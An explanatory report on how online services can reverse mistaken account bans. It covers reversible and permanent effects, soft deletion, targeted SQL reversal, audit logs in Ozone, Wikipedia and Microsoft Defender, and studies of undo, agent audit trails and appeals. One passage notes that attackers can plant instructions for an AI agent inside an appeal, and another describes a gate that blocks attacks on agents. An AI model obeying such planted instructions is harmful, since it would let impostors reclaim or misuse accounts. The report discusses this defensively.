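Even a well-tested procedure cannot undo every effect of a ban. Darapaneni and colleagues caution that whether an action is "reversible" depends on its effects in the world, not on the database, since people may already have read an email by the time the sender recalls it. The table applies that test to seven possible effects. An effect is restorable if the service can put back the earlier state, compensable if it can only offer something in its place, and permanent if it can do neither.

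| Effect | Class | What the service can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login flag | Restorable | Set the account back to "enabled" | The time without access |
| Sessions | Compensable | Let the user log in again and issue new tokens | Unsaved drafts may be gone |
| API keys | Restorable if suspended; compensable if destroyed | Reactivate the old key or issue a new one | The customer's product was down, and someone must install a new key |
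| Linked accounts | Restorable | Reopen each account that the service closed only because of this ban | Other companies may keep acting on a shared report |
| Stored data after its deletion date | Permanent | Nothing, unless a backup or the user's own export survives | Lost messages, pictures and contacts |
| Lost income | Compensable | Pay an estimate of the earnings | Debt, eviction or customers who have gone elsewhere |
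| Report to police | Permanent | Send a correction that identifies the original report | Officers have read the report and may have acted on it |

Whether a revoked API key can be restored depends on how engineers designed the key service before the ban. If revoking K1 only marks it inactive, the network can reactivate it and the volunteer's program will work again. If the service deletes the key, the network has to issue a new one, and the volunteer must install it wherever the old one was in use. Even when the old key can be restored, a new one is better if the account was disabled because of a suspected break-in, since the intruder may still have the old key.

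Lost income is hard to compensate fully, even though the harm is in money. A driver who averaged $150 a day and lost 12 days could receive $1,800, but this estimate depends on past earnings, and a new driver has almost none. Late payment also doesn't reverse an eviction. A platform can't work out what a shopkeeper lost when regular customers could no longer find the shop's page.

Garcia-Molina and Salem discuss three actions that are hard to undo. After posting a letter, the sender can post a second one explaining the problem. After printing a cheque, a company can tell the bank to stop the payment. After a missile is fired, there may be nothing anyone can do. A report to the police is like the letter at first, because the service can write again and admit its mistake. But if officers have already searched the user's home, a second letter won't undo the search, so the table marks the report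 as permanent.

Waghmare and Sufi are stricter than the table. They class changes to access and credentials as "hard to recover" and recommend that an AI agent ask a person before each one. They class disclosures to outsiders as "irreversible" and would never leave an irreversible action to an agent alone. A program can reset a login flag in a second, but they rate an action by its worst effect, and disabling an account that somebody uses for work usually affects more than the flag.

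### Designs that keep reversal possible

A service can prevent the permanent loss of stored data because it chooses when to delete that data. In April 2022, staff at Atlassian, which makes workplace software, ran a script that was supposed to remove an app from customers' sites, but the list they gave it contained identifiers for the sites themselves. The deletion interface accepted both types of identifier without warning staff which type it had received, and deletions took effect at once. In 23 minutes the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

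TechRadar quoted Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, as saying the script had two modes: "mark for deletion", for everyday work where staff might want the data back, and "permanently delete", for data that compliance rules required them to remove. Staff ran it in the second mode by mistake; the first would have done less damage. Nine days later, around 55 per cent of the affected customers had their data and services back.

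In an August update, Atlassian (2022) promised "soft deletes" across all its systems, with staged rollouts and a tested rollback plan. A soft delete hides data from users but leaves the stored copy in place. By November, Atlassian had reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions and was preparing a control called "Site Delayed Deletion". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general technique as write staging. An agent's change goes into a pending layer and remains reversible until someone explicitly makes it final.

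For bans, this means disabling first and deleting much later. The network could hide the volunteer's posts on the day of the ban and schedule their deletion for 90 days afterwards. An appeal should pause the deletion, since otherwise the data could be gone before a slow reviewer reaches the case. The delay conflicts with privacy when users want their data gone, so it should apply mainly to deletions that the service starts. A service that lets banned users delete their own accounts, as Anthropic does, should warn them on the same screen that deletion may end any chance of recovering the account, because an angry user might delete it on the first evening and win an appeal the following week.

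An expiry date protects users whose mistaken bans nobody discovers. If the network let every ban by software lapse after 14 days unless a person confirmed it, the volunteer would be back within two weeks even if no engineer noticed the fault in version 41. But checking 12,000 bans at three minutes each would take 600 hours, and real spammers would return if the reviewers fell behind. Reviewers in a hurry might also confirm bans without looking at the posts, which would make a false ban permanent under a person's name. The timer should also end only the ban it was set for. If it simply enabled the account on day 14, it would reopen the account even if the network had banned it again on day 10 for fraud.

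Banned users can export their data through the same restricted login they use to appeal, which gives them a copy outside the service's control. If the deletion date passes, they still have the pictures and messages they exported, but the export cannot restore their audience. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold, who may have done nothing wrong themselves, can request a review from the restricted screen.

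Finally, the service must be able to reopen a closed appeal. Suppose the volunteer appeals at noon. At 14:00 a reviewer compares the score of 0.91 with the threshold of 0.90, sees that the software followed the rule and rejects the appeal. An hour later the engineer withdraws version 41. If the rejection is final, the volunteer remains banned under a rule the network has abandoned, while people who never appealed get their accounts back. The network can limit reopening to cases with new evidence or a faulty rule, to prevent people from resubmitting the same appeal. Its own staff should also be able to reopen a case, because users cannot tell when an engineer has found a fault.

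### Reversing the bans under version 41

After withdrawing version 41, the network has 12,000 bans to review. Version 40 would also have disabled 1,700 of these accounts, because they scored 0.95 or higher. Another 300 scored lower, but a separate program found that they had broken a different rule by posting links to a fake bank login page. The remaining 10,000 bans are based only on version 41.

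Staff can select them with a query in SQL, a common language for searching databases:

```sql
SELECT b.action_id, b.account_id
FROM actions AS b
WHERE b.kind = 'disable_account'
  AND b.rule = 'link_spam'
  AND b.rule_version = 41
  AND b.score < 0.95
  AND NOT EXISTS (
        SELECT 1 FROM violations AS v
        WHERE v.account_id = b.account_id
          AND v.rule <> 'link_spam'
          AND v.status = 'awaiting_penalty')
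  AND NOT EXISTS (
        SELECT 1 FROM actions AS r
        WHERE r.reverses = b.action_id);
```

The opening conditions find bans made under version 41 with scores that would not have led to a ban under version 40. The first "NOT EXISTS" leaves out accounts with another confirmed violation that the network has not yet penalised, which removes the 300. The second leaves out bans already reversed, perhaps after an appeal.

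The words "awaiting_penalty" matter for account 80317 because the volunteer had an earlier warning. If the query left out every account with any other violation, the volunteer would stay banned for something the network had already dealt with. The query also relies on the program that found the fake bank links having recorded violations on accounts that were already disabled. If the program had skipped those accounts, the 300 would appear in the results and get their access back.

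Instead of leaving those 300 accounts closed under the spam ban, the network needs to open a new action against each one, citing the fake login page, and send a new notice. Otherwise the owners will prepare appeals against a spam charge that no longer matters. If the rule against fake login pages calls only for a week's suspension, the account should reopen when that week ends.

Restoring the whole database from a backup made at 08:59, before version 41 took effect, would bring back the 10,000 accounts but erase everything that all the network's users had done since then. Copying back only the affected accounts does less harm but repeats the mistake of writing the old seat count into the airline's database. Suppose the staff reverse the bans two days later. In the meantime, the volunteer has used the restricted screen to replace an outdated email address and delete an old photo album, and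 another member has blocked the account. The backup would bring back the outdated address and the deleted album, and could remove the block. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same kind of loss in their file tests, where restoring a complete earlier copy erased later edits.

The network should therefore change only what the ban changed, and only if nobody has changed it since. For the volunteer's login, the command could be:

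```sql
UPDATE accounts
SET login = 'enabled', disabled_by = NULL
WHERE account_id = 80317
  AND disabled_by = 'A-5523';
```

If another action has since disabled the account, the last line no longer matches, the database changes nothing, and the program passes the case to a person. A service that expects overlapping bans can store a list of reasons for each account and enable the login only when the list is empty. The same check applies to key K1, which should stay revoked if the volunteer reported during those two days that it had leaked.

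Each reversal is an action in its own right and needs its own entries in the audit log. The entries for account 80317 might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Batch R-12: about to reverse 10,000 bans under link spam, version 41; approved by the head of enforcement; query and list of results saved |
| 14:03:10 | A-9108: about to reverse A-5523 on account 80317 |
| 14:03:11 | A-9108: login enabled |
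| 14:03:12 | A-9108: K1 reactivated; K2 left revoked |
| 14:03:13 | A-9108: spam strike removed; direct-message limit left unchanged |
| 14:03:15 | A-9108: correction notice sent; reversal of A-5523 complete |

The network has to save the query's results because reversed bans will drop out if the query is run again later. The correction notice goes out last, which departs from the strict reverse order of a saga. The ban notice was the final step of the ban, so strict reverse order would send the correction first, and the volunteer might try to log in before the account was open. It also makes sense to start with a hundred accounts and check them before continuing, in case the reversal has a fault of its own.

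In 2010, Valve, the company behind the gaming service Steam, reversed about 12,000 erroneous bans from the game *Modern Warfare 2*. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve Apologise For VAC Goof* reproduces a letter in which the company admits to issuing the bans over two weeks. Its anti-cheating software had compared a game file on disk with a copy in memory, and the two could differ while Steam was updating the file. According to Engadget (2010), Valve also promised each player a copy of another game, *Left 4 Dead 2*, and one to give away. The free games compensated players for the days of play they had lost, which Valve could not restore.

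Atlassian had a harder time restoring far fewer customers. iTnews, in *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, reported that the company could already restore data for a single customer who had deleted something by accident, and could rebuild the service for all customers at once after a disaster. It had not automated restoring several hundred customers while everyone else kept working. A bad enforcement rule creates the same kind of task, so a service that has practised only single appeals and full disaster recovery may be unprepared.

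### Final bans and fraudulent recoveries

Some conduct seems to call for a ban that nobody can ever lift. If a man uses an account to groom children or stalk a former partner, his victims have a strong interest in knowing that he won't return. Repeated appeals could force them to relive what happened. And as long as the service can restore the account, a careless employee or a new owner with different views could do so.

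This objection treats a ban with no end date as one that nobody can undo. A service may be certain that grooming deserves permanent exclusion and still be wrong about who did it, since a hijacker may have controlled the account at the time. A false accusation of grooming harms an innocent person more than a spam ban does, so the severity of the offence is a poor reason to destroy the means of correction. A reversible ban can still be hard to reverse. The service can refuse to look at a case again without new evidence, require two senior reviewers who took no part in the original decision to agree, and keep the account disabled until they do. It should also take more care before steps it cannot reverse. Darapaneni and colleagues want someone to review an irreversible action before it happens, although a service with a legal duty to report a suspected crime quickly may have little time for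 this.

Keeping a disabled account restorable has drawbacks that stricter rules do not remove. The service can promise the victim only that it will probably never restore the account, which is less reassuring than knowing that it cannot. The service must also keep data about a person it has expelled. Some of that data may be illegal to keep in ordinary storage, but a later reviewer may need it to judge whether the accusation was true.

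The other difficulty is that attackers can use any recovery route that works for honest users. Someone who hijacks an account and gets it banned for spam can file an appeal in the owner's name. If a security tool locks an intruder out of an employee's account, the intruder can phone the help desk and pretend to be the employee. An attacker can also hide instructions for an AI agent in an appeal, just as in a post. This is a drawback of giving every agent the compensating action for each of its tools. As with bans, the agent should propose the reversal without holding the credentials to carry it out.

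Several measures make fraud harder. The service can confirm the owner's identity through a phone number or address that was on file before the suspicious activity began. It can send notice of the planned restoration to all the old contact details and wait 48 hours for objections. It can also restore access in stages, starting with reading and export, then posting, and finally new API keys. If the applicant proves to be an impostor, the service can stop before the account does more damage, though an early export would already have exposed the owner's messages. If an account shows signs of hijacking, export should wait until the identity check is complete.

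Each of these checks rejects some rightful owners, accepts some impostors, or both. A thief who has taken a user's phone may be able to enter the confirmation code when the owner cannot. Asking for an identity document helps some owners, but it excludes people without papers and exposes those who write under a pseudonym for their own safety. The checks also take time, and a driver loses more income with each day of review. A platform could pay drivers while it investigates, but it would then be paying some impostors too.

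## Working systems that log and undo account actions

Many of the designs described so far are proposals, but three systems in everyday use already log account actions and let staff reverse them: Bluesky's moderation tool Ozone, Wikipedia's public block log, and the automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender. None of them has every field in the volunteer's record. Their documentation shows what each can store, but not how carefully staff fill in the records.

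### Ozone

Bluesky released Ozone as open-source software, so other groups can run copies of it. Bluesky says its own moderators use it every day. In Ozone, "takedown" means either disabling an account or removing a single post.

Ahamed, in *Evented architecture for moderation system*, describes a November 2023 rewrite that moved reports and moderation actions into a separate table of events and renamed the central function from "takeModerationAction" to "emitModerationEvent". Bluesky's *tools.ozone.moderation.emitEvent* shows that moderators' tools now send takedowns and reversals to the same function as two types of event. Disabling an account through Ozone therefore creates a log entry in the same step.

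Every event must have a number, a subject (the account or post concerned), a creator and a time. An optional field names the tool that sent it, for example "automod" for an automated program. pub.dev's *toolsOzoneModerationDefs top-level constant*, a copy of Ozone's data definitions for programmers who use the Dart language, also gives the fields specific to each type:

| Field | In a takedown | In a reversal |
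|---|---|---|
| Comment | Free text | The reasoning behind the reversal |
| Policies | Up to five policies behind the decision | Up to five policies whose takedown the moderator is reversing |
| Severity | Level of the violation | Usually the level of the latest violation |
| Strikes | Number to add, with an expiry date | Number to subtract |
| Duration | Hours until the takedown expires | None |
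| Services | Where the takedown applies | None |

All these fields are optional, so a moderator can issue a takedown in Ozone without giving a reason. To revoke an account's credentials, however, the moderator must enter a comment. Ozone has no event type for reversing that revocation, so lifting a takedown would not restore credentials that a moderator had revoked separately.

A reversal has no field that identifies the takedown it undoes. A reviewer has to match the two by account and time, which gets harder when an account has had several takedowns. Ahamed's rewrite added a check on the sequence of takedown events, which should help if it prevents overlapping takedowns. The number of strikes to subtract usually comes from the latest violation, so a moderator correcting an older mistake may have to change it by hand. A takedown can also mark all other reports about the account's content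 as resolved, but the reversal has no setting that reopens them.

Ozone also keeps a current status for each account, separate from the history. It shows whether a takedown is in force, when a suspension ends, whether an appeal is waiting and how many strikes are active. A support worker can check the status without reading years of events, and an investigator can still open the events to see what led to it.

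A moderator enters the length of a temporary takedown in hours, and the takedown expires automatically after that time. Ahamed's list includes a periodic process that reverses events and a passing test of automatic reversal. If this process stopped running, suspended users would presumably stay locked out, so an operator would want an alarm for suspensions that continue past their end date.

Moderators can also schedule a takedown. A scheduled takedown can be pending, executed, cancelled or failed, according to pub.dev. Ozone stores the reason for the last failure and, after a success, the number of the resulting event. This is close to writing one log entry before an action and another after it. An immediate takedown has no such pair of entries, but a program watching the network can add an event when the server hosting an account reports that the account is suspended or taken down. Staff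 could compare those reports with the takedowns in the log to find bans that never took effect.

The definitions have no dedicated field for a rule version, a model version or a classifier's score. Ozone's "priority score", from 0 to 100, only ranks cases in the queue. An operator who uses Osprey or another automated system could put these details in the free-form metadata about the sending tool, but Ozone doesn't require it. The log is also not strictly append-only, because moderators can purge all of an account's age-check events if they give a reason.

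Under Bluesky's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026), administrators and moderators can take down accounts, while triage staff can only sort, escalate and close reports. The same update added a timeline to each report that shows who changed the report's state, when, and whether a program did it. Bluesky acknowledged that Ozone had made it hard to trace how a report led to a decision. The new workflow is still in beta and runs alongside the old one.

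The log can endanger moderators because each event names the moderator's account. Bluesky's *Ozone User Guide* warns that a hack or a leaked screenshot could reveal who took a particular action, and it suggests that people doing riskier work log in under pseudonyms or share one account. Pseudonyms still let a team lead tell moderators apart, but if moderators share an account, the log can't show which of them approved a bad takedown.

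Users see little of this record. Comments stay within the team, and the 2024 guide describes notices as emails that moderators send by hand. At that time, Ozone saved the name of the email template but not the full text. The newer definitions have fields for the text and for whether the email arrived, so a reviewer can check what the user was told.

### Wikipedia's block log

Wikipedia makes its equivalent record public. A block there normally stops someone from editing but not from reading. Volunteer administrators impose blocks by hand, and automated accounts with administrator rights, known as adminbots, have also imposed them. A typical target for these bots is an open proxy, a server that lets anyone connect through it and so hides their location.

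Each log entry gives the time, the administrator, the blocked account or internet address, the duration and usually a reason. A bot's blocks appear under its own name in the same format as a person's. Suppose a bot blocks an address for a year on 3 May, and an administrator lifts the block on 5 May because the address has a new owner. The unblock appears as a second entry with its own name, time and reason, and the first entry doesn't change. If the block instead expires after a year, the software adds no entry, so readers have to work out the end date themselves.

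From these entries, an outsider can work out how many of a bot's blocks administrators later lifted, and how long each lasted, without asking anyone for data. The number of lifted blocks is a poor measure of false bans, because an administrator may unblock someone who has apologised for real vandalism, and a newcomer blocked by mistake may leave without appealing. A reason such as "open proxy" records only the bot's conclusion, which a reader can't check without the result of the bot's scan. The log also has no field for the version of the bot's code, although the operator can type one into the reason.

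Publishing a log can harm the people listed in it, because an accusation of vandalism stays next to a username, which may be the person's real name, even after an administrator withdraws the accusation. Administrators can hide details of an entry in serious cases. The EU's public database of moderation decisions avoids this problem by leaving out personal data, but readers can't follow an account from its ban to the ban's reversal.

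### Microsoft Defender

When Defender disables an employee's account over a suspected intrusion, the company's security staff can find the action in several places. The incident page labels the user as suspended. The Action center lists past automatic and manual responses from across the company, but according to Microsoft, it doesn't show their current status, which makes it hard to see which measures remain in place after a large incident. A newer Activities tab, still in preview, shows the actions within one incident and whether each is still in force.

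A search of domain controllers returns both automatic and manual disablements. To find the automatic ones, staff can also filter the Activities tab for actions performed by "AttackDisruption", though the results still include actions by predictive shielding, a feature that applies protective measures before an attack reaches its next target. To search the whole company, staff can use the DisruptionAndResponseEvents table, which lists the time, type of action, category of attack and account.

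Defender can either disable a user or "contain" one by blocking their attempts to sign in or reach resources, and an analyst has to know which it did before undoing it. The security blogger Appel notes that disabling runs through Defender for Identity and containment through Defender for Endpoint. Microsoft explains that staff of a small business using Defender can release a contained user by choosing "Undo" in the Action center's History tab. To restore a disabled account, an analyst selects "enable user" on the incident page or in the details of the action.

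The employer's IT or security team decides whether to release a locked account. The employee can't release it, and has to reach the team by phone or in person if the lock also cut off email. Microsoft advises staff to finish investigating before they release anyone, since an attacker who still has the password could continue the attack. This protects the company, but if the alarm was false, a careful two-day investigation leaves an employee who did nothing wrong without email for two days.

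"Enable user" reverses the disablement but does little else. If staff also revoked the user's sessions or disabled registered devices, they have to deal with those changes separately. They also have to release any device that Defender contained during the same incident. Defender can also act on accounts in outside services such as Okta and Amazon's AWS, a feature Microsoft lists as a preview, so a thorough analyst would check those accounts too. None of these steps undoes harm that the lockout caused, such as a missed deadline.

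Defender logs each attempt it blocks because a user is contained. After a false alarm, the company can use these entries to work out some of the damage, since they record which files or systems the employee tried to reach and when. This could help a manager decide which deadlines to extend.

### How the three records compare

| Point | Ozone | Wikipedia's block log | Microsoft Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
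| Who can read it? | The moderation team | Anyone | The customer's security staff |
| Does it record the reason? | If the moderator enters a comment or policy | Usually, as a short text | Yes, as the category of attack and the incident's full story |
| Does it record the rule or model version? | No dedicated field; free-form metadata could hold it | No dedicated field; the operator could add it to the reason | None among the columns in Microsoft's sample queries |
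| Is reversal built in? | Yes for takedowns; no matching action for revoked credentials | Yes | Yes for the account; other measures need separate steps |
| How long do entries last? | No general expiry in the definitions; moderators can purge age-check events | Indefinitely, though administrators can hide details | Microsoft's guide gives no period; its sample searches for disablements go back 30 or 90 days |

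The missing version would make a mistake like version 41 harder to correct. In Ozone, staff could find all 12,000 takedowns by searching for those the automated account made between 09:00 and 15:00. Without a stored score, they could not separate the 1,700 accounts that version 40 would also have disabled. On Wikipedia, an outsider could run the same search and publish the list, but could not separate those accounts either. A company using Defender could find its own employees' disabled accounts but not those at other companies hit by the same faulty detection, so Microsoft would have to run the wider search.

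The time of a ban does not reliably show which version of a rule caused it. Operators should release new rules gradually, but the old and new versions then run side by side, and two bans from the same minute can have different causes. An automated account may also enforce several rules at once. To record the cause, the operator's program would only have to write an entry such as "link spam, version 41, score 0.91" in Ozone's metadata field each time it acted.

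These systems show that keeping such records is practical. Ozone serves a public social network, and its queue manager can reroute up to 5,000 reports in one operation while logging each attempt. Wikipedia, one of the world's most visited websites, has run its log for about two decades, with volunteers writing many of the entries. In all three systems, staff can restore a disabled account with an ordinary command, without asking an engineer to edit a database. The documentation gives less evidence that staff can restore many accounts quickly. Ozone's bulk tool sorts reports but doesn't restore accounts, and Microsoft's instructions for "enable user" describe selecting one account at a time.

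Nothing in this documentation shows that the records reduce false bans. Testing this would require comparing error rates with and without the records, on similar cases and under the same rules. Bluesky's change in November 2023 might have allowed a before-and-after comparison, but the tests on Ahamed's list checked whether the software worked and did not measure how many people wrongly lost their accounts. Counting reversals would not answer the question either, because if a better log helps moderators find old mistakes, reversals will rise even though the rules are no worse than before.

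## Experiments on audit records, undo and appeals

Researchers have tested several aspects of audit records, undo and appeals under controlled conditions. Most of the technical tests use files, databases and AI agents instead of banned accounts. The experiments on appeals are closer to actual account bans, and one used real bans.

### Undoing a change after others have kept working

Waghmare and Sufi list a full record of the prior state as one of their three conditions for exact restoration. They also tested restoring from such a record after other people had kept working. In each trial, an agent edited a text file, a second writer sometimes edited it too, and the researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit. They used four versions of the file, which differed only in character encoding and line endings. They tested each version in four scenarios with three recovery methods, making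 48 observations.

The simplest method restored a saved copy of the whole file. A guarded method did the same, but only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third method, a three-way merge, used the saved copy to identify the agent's changes and tried to undo only those.

| Scenario | Whole saved copy | Copy only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file later | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
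| Someone later edited another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| Someone later edited the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| The system could not save a copy first | Blocked the agent's edit | Blocked the agent's edit | Blocked the agent's edit |

All four versions of the file gave the same result in every cell. Restoring the whole copy erased later work in all eight trials that had any. The guard never lost anyone's work, but in those eight trials it left the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

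A guard on an entire account would be too strict for the social network, because the volunteer's new email address alone would block the restoration. The network therefore checks each setting separately.

Waghmare and Sufi also tried six existing tools for Git, which programmers use to save successive versions of their files, and for SQLite, a small database. They ran 16 scenarios with two sample texts each, for 32 observations, and got the same results when they repeated the full set. Undoing an ordinary commit (a saved version in Git) worked both times. Undoing a commit that had completed a merge of two lines of work restored the files but not Git's markers for a merge in progress.

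In another scenario, the agent committed a faulty version and a colleague then committed a new one. The command to go back one version removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A moderator who reverses "the latest takedown" on an account could similarly reverse the wrong one if there have been two.

In the database tests, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's work by deleting the table. This also deleted the other person's row. The loss is harder to notice because the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so the recovery would have passed a simple comparison. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery must check that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate changes remain.

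In an SQLite experiment, researchers saved a value before the agent changed it, then ran a command that would restore it only if the row still held the agent's value. The command worked in all four trials where nobody had changed the row since. In the two trials where somebody had, it left the newer value in place. The network's command to reopen account 80317 depends on the same kind of condition.

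Researchers tested whether browsers recover unfinished text, which a user may lose when a service ends a session. They typed a draft, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox brought back text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor. Drafts survived in all three if the page had saved them in the browser's storage after every change. The researchers did not log anyone out, so a ban might give different results.

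The researchers also keep a registry that labels 536 tools by how reversible their effects are, from no effect to irreversible. To check these draft labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Sufi's rating matched the label for 75 tools, was stricter for 67 and was more lenient for six. The sample included all 31 tools labeled as allowing exact restoration, and Sufi agreed with that label for only one.

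This review is weak evidence about which labels are right, because Sufi co-authored the paper and made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. But a match rate of about half suggests that people can read the same definition of "restorable" very differently, so a service should test its reversals before relying on such a label.

The recovery tests also have limits. The paper is a preprint, and the researchers used only made-up files and databases. Edits always happened one after another, so no trial covers a user changing an account while staff restore it. The researchers also did not test withdrawing or restoring access, although losing access is the main effect of a ban.

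### How long it takes to record an action

A program that writes a log entry before every action has to wait for the log. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, report how long a similar check takes for AI agents. They first set out five properties that a system needs if an auditor is to reach a defensible verdict on what an agent did:

- Action recoverability means that the record contains each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it.
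- Lifecycle coverage means that it also includes the surrounding events, such as retries, refusals and approvals.
- Policy checkability means that someone can work out from the record whether the action followed a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution means that the record leads back from the program that acted to whoever set it in motion.
- Evidence integrity concerns the protection of the record against later changes. The strongest level adds digital signatures to a hash chain.

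They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many other events the log contains. Suppose the network requires a person to approve any ban with a score below 0.92. A log of 12,000 bans with exact times but no scores cannot show whether staff obeyed that rule even once.

Nian and colleagues timed Aegis, a program they developed. It intercepts an agent's call to another program, searches the contents for signs of danger and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and produces a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These times include sending the call to Aegis and checking it against the policies,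 as well as recording it.

At the median speed, the 12,000 bans under version 41 would have taken about 100 seconds longer in total, spread over six hours. For a service of that size, speed is a poor reason to leave out the record. A service that stores its log on a distant server, or waits for outside confirmation of each entry, would have to measure its own delay.

In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 of the researchers' prepared attacks. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent. A similar gate in front of a service's account functions might occasionally hold up a legitimate reversal, and someone would need to notice the delay.

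Nian and colleagues also examined what an auditor can recover after the logs are lost, in cases where several AI agents write a text together. While each agent writes, the software adds a faint statistical pattern to its choice of words. An auditor with the right key can later use the pattern to estimate which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, it attributed only 21 to 24 per cent correctly, while the methods they compared it with attributed at most 4 per cent.

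Such a method might show which agent wrote a ban notice, but it could not show which posts the agent had examined or whether the ban followed the rules. Nian and colleagues say it is no substitute for good logging.

All this evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they accept that independent replication would strengthen it. They have not yet fully audited a working system. Their timings show that keeping detailed records takes little enough time to be practical for a service, but they do not show that auditors who have those records reach the right verdict more often.

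### Correcting a mistake and feeling fairly treated

The record matters to a banned user mainly if it leads to a better appeal. In a large online experiment reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested whether the chance to appeal changes how people see an automated moderation decision against them. They compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decision and how much control they felt they had.

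No form of appeal did better than having no appeal, which surprised the researchers. The appeals participants wrote suggest one reason. Many disputed the particular decision, but people also objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, and reviewing one post again does not answer those objections.

The experiment is six years old, but a more important limit is that participants responded to hypothetical cases and nothing they wrote could change the outcome, as *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) points out. The experiment therefore shows how people feel when they state their case and lose. People who appeal a real ban and quickly get their account back may feel quite different.

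Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that the result does not hold everywhere. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of an algorithm for distributing goods, in which letting people contest decisions did make the process seem fairer, because it helped them realise the limits of any such decision. The researchers also ran nine design workshops with 33 people from groups that moderation has often harmed. Participants wanted people like themselves represented in the process, better communication and more compassion, little of which an ordinary appeal form offers.

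In her doctoral research, *Configuration and control in social media systems*, Vaccaro (2020) found that control settings made social media users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. This finding concerns settings, not appeals, but a satisfaction survey might be a poor way to judge an appeals process for the same reason, since users might rate the process well even if their appeals had no effect.

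Atreja and colleagues tested a change to the appeal process for real bans with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million users. The moderators had a heavy workload because a user could send an appeal in seconds, while a moderator might spend a long time investigating it. Across Reddit, moderators permanently banned more than 4.9 million users from individual communities in 2021. If just 5 per cent of those users had appealed, moderators would have received about 250,000 appeals.

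For four months, the researchers randomly divided the users who appealed into two groups. One group used Reddit's normal process and messaged the moderators directly. The other group first had to fill in a form about their past behaviour and their understanding of the community's rules, and the moderators saw only the appeals of users who had finished it. In both groups, a person made every final decision.

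About 70 per cent of the people who received the form gave up, so the moderators reviewed only 30 per cent of that group's appeals. They still granted roughly as many as in the other group. They also saw far less abuse, because 91 per cent of the abusive appeals came from people who never completed the form. On this evidence, a service can make appealing harder without reducing the number of people who get back in.

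The new process could readmit as many people as the normal one but fewer innocent people. Suppose the moderators readmit ten people under each process. Under the normal process, eight of the ten had done nothing wrong, but under the new one only five of the ten were innocent, because some innocent people took offence at the form and left. The form might well have this effect, since a question about past behaviour is easier to answer for someone who broke a rule and regrets it than for someone who broke none.

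As with lifted blocks on Wikipedia, a granted appeal doesn't prove that the ban was a mistake, because the moderators also considered whether a user had reflected on their behaviour and knew the community's rules. To count corrected errors, researchers would need a separate judgement on whether each user had broken the rule.

A service therefore has to measure separately whether it corrects errors and whether users feel fairly treated. If an engineer restores the volunteer's account in a batch of 10,000 and sends no explanation, the network has corrected its error, but the volunteer may still feel badly treated. The volunteer may instead feel respected by a courteous reviewer who listens and explains the spam rule well, but who wrongly upholds the ban because the record contains no copy of the flood warning.

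Poor ratings can also reflect a process that fails. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) reports interviews with people who had lost accounts or content. They described the appeals as opaque, unfair and unjust, and the paper found that transgender users and sex workers in particular faced serious barriers to getting their accounts back. Interviews cannot show how common such failures are. But unlike the participants in the 2020 experiment, these people had real accounts at stake, and more sympathetic wording would not have restored them.

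### Explanations to users and to reviewers

Studies of explanations given after a post is removed have been more encouraging than the experiment on appeals. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) studied Reddit users whose posts had been removed, and linked helpful feedback to better attitudes about fairness and more willingness to post again. In *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, Patel and Wohn (2024) describe other research with a similar result. They also ran an online experiment on how explanations affect the sense of fairness across contexts and kinds of harmful content.

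The effect of an explanation seems to depend on context. *Who, Why, and How* analyses 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. After routine removals, longer explanations were associated with less resistance from users. After serious violations, longer explanations could backfire, and messages with more emotional emphasis did better. The researchers tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and only 33 results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

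These messages were not assigned at random. Moderators may have written longer messages to users they expected to argue, in which case the length did not cause the resistance. The messages also concerned removed posts, and someone who has lost a whole account may want more detail than someone who has lost one picture. The results still give a service reason to test its ban notices separately for spam and for threats instead of assuming that one template suits both.

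Explanations may also help the person who decides. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with 48 people recruited online, who made parole decisions alone, with a recommendation from an AI system, and with a recommendation plus an explanation of how biased it might be. Every participant did all three, in varied order so that practice would not distort the comparison. As the title indicates, the explanations made the decisions fairer.

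A random number generator produced the explanations, so the experiment tests how people respond to such information, not whether a real system can supply it accurately. The experiment is also small, and parole differs from an appeal against a spam ban. But account reviewers face the same problem. The reviewer who rejected the volunteer's appeal had only compared the score with the threshold. If the screen had also shown that version 41 was five hours old and had tripled the usual number of bans, the reviewer might have looked at the posts.

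### Testing whether fuller logs reduce false bans

None of these experiments gave some staff a fuller log than others and then counted the false bans. A log could affect that count in two ways that need separate tests. It may help a reviewer reverse the ban it records, and it may help an engineer find a faulty rule sooner, which would prevent later false bans.

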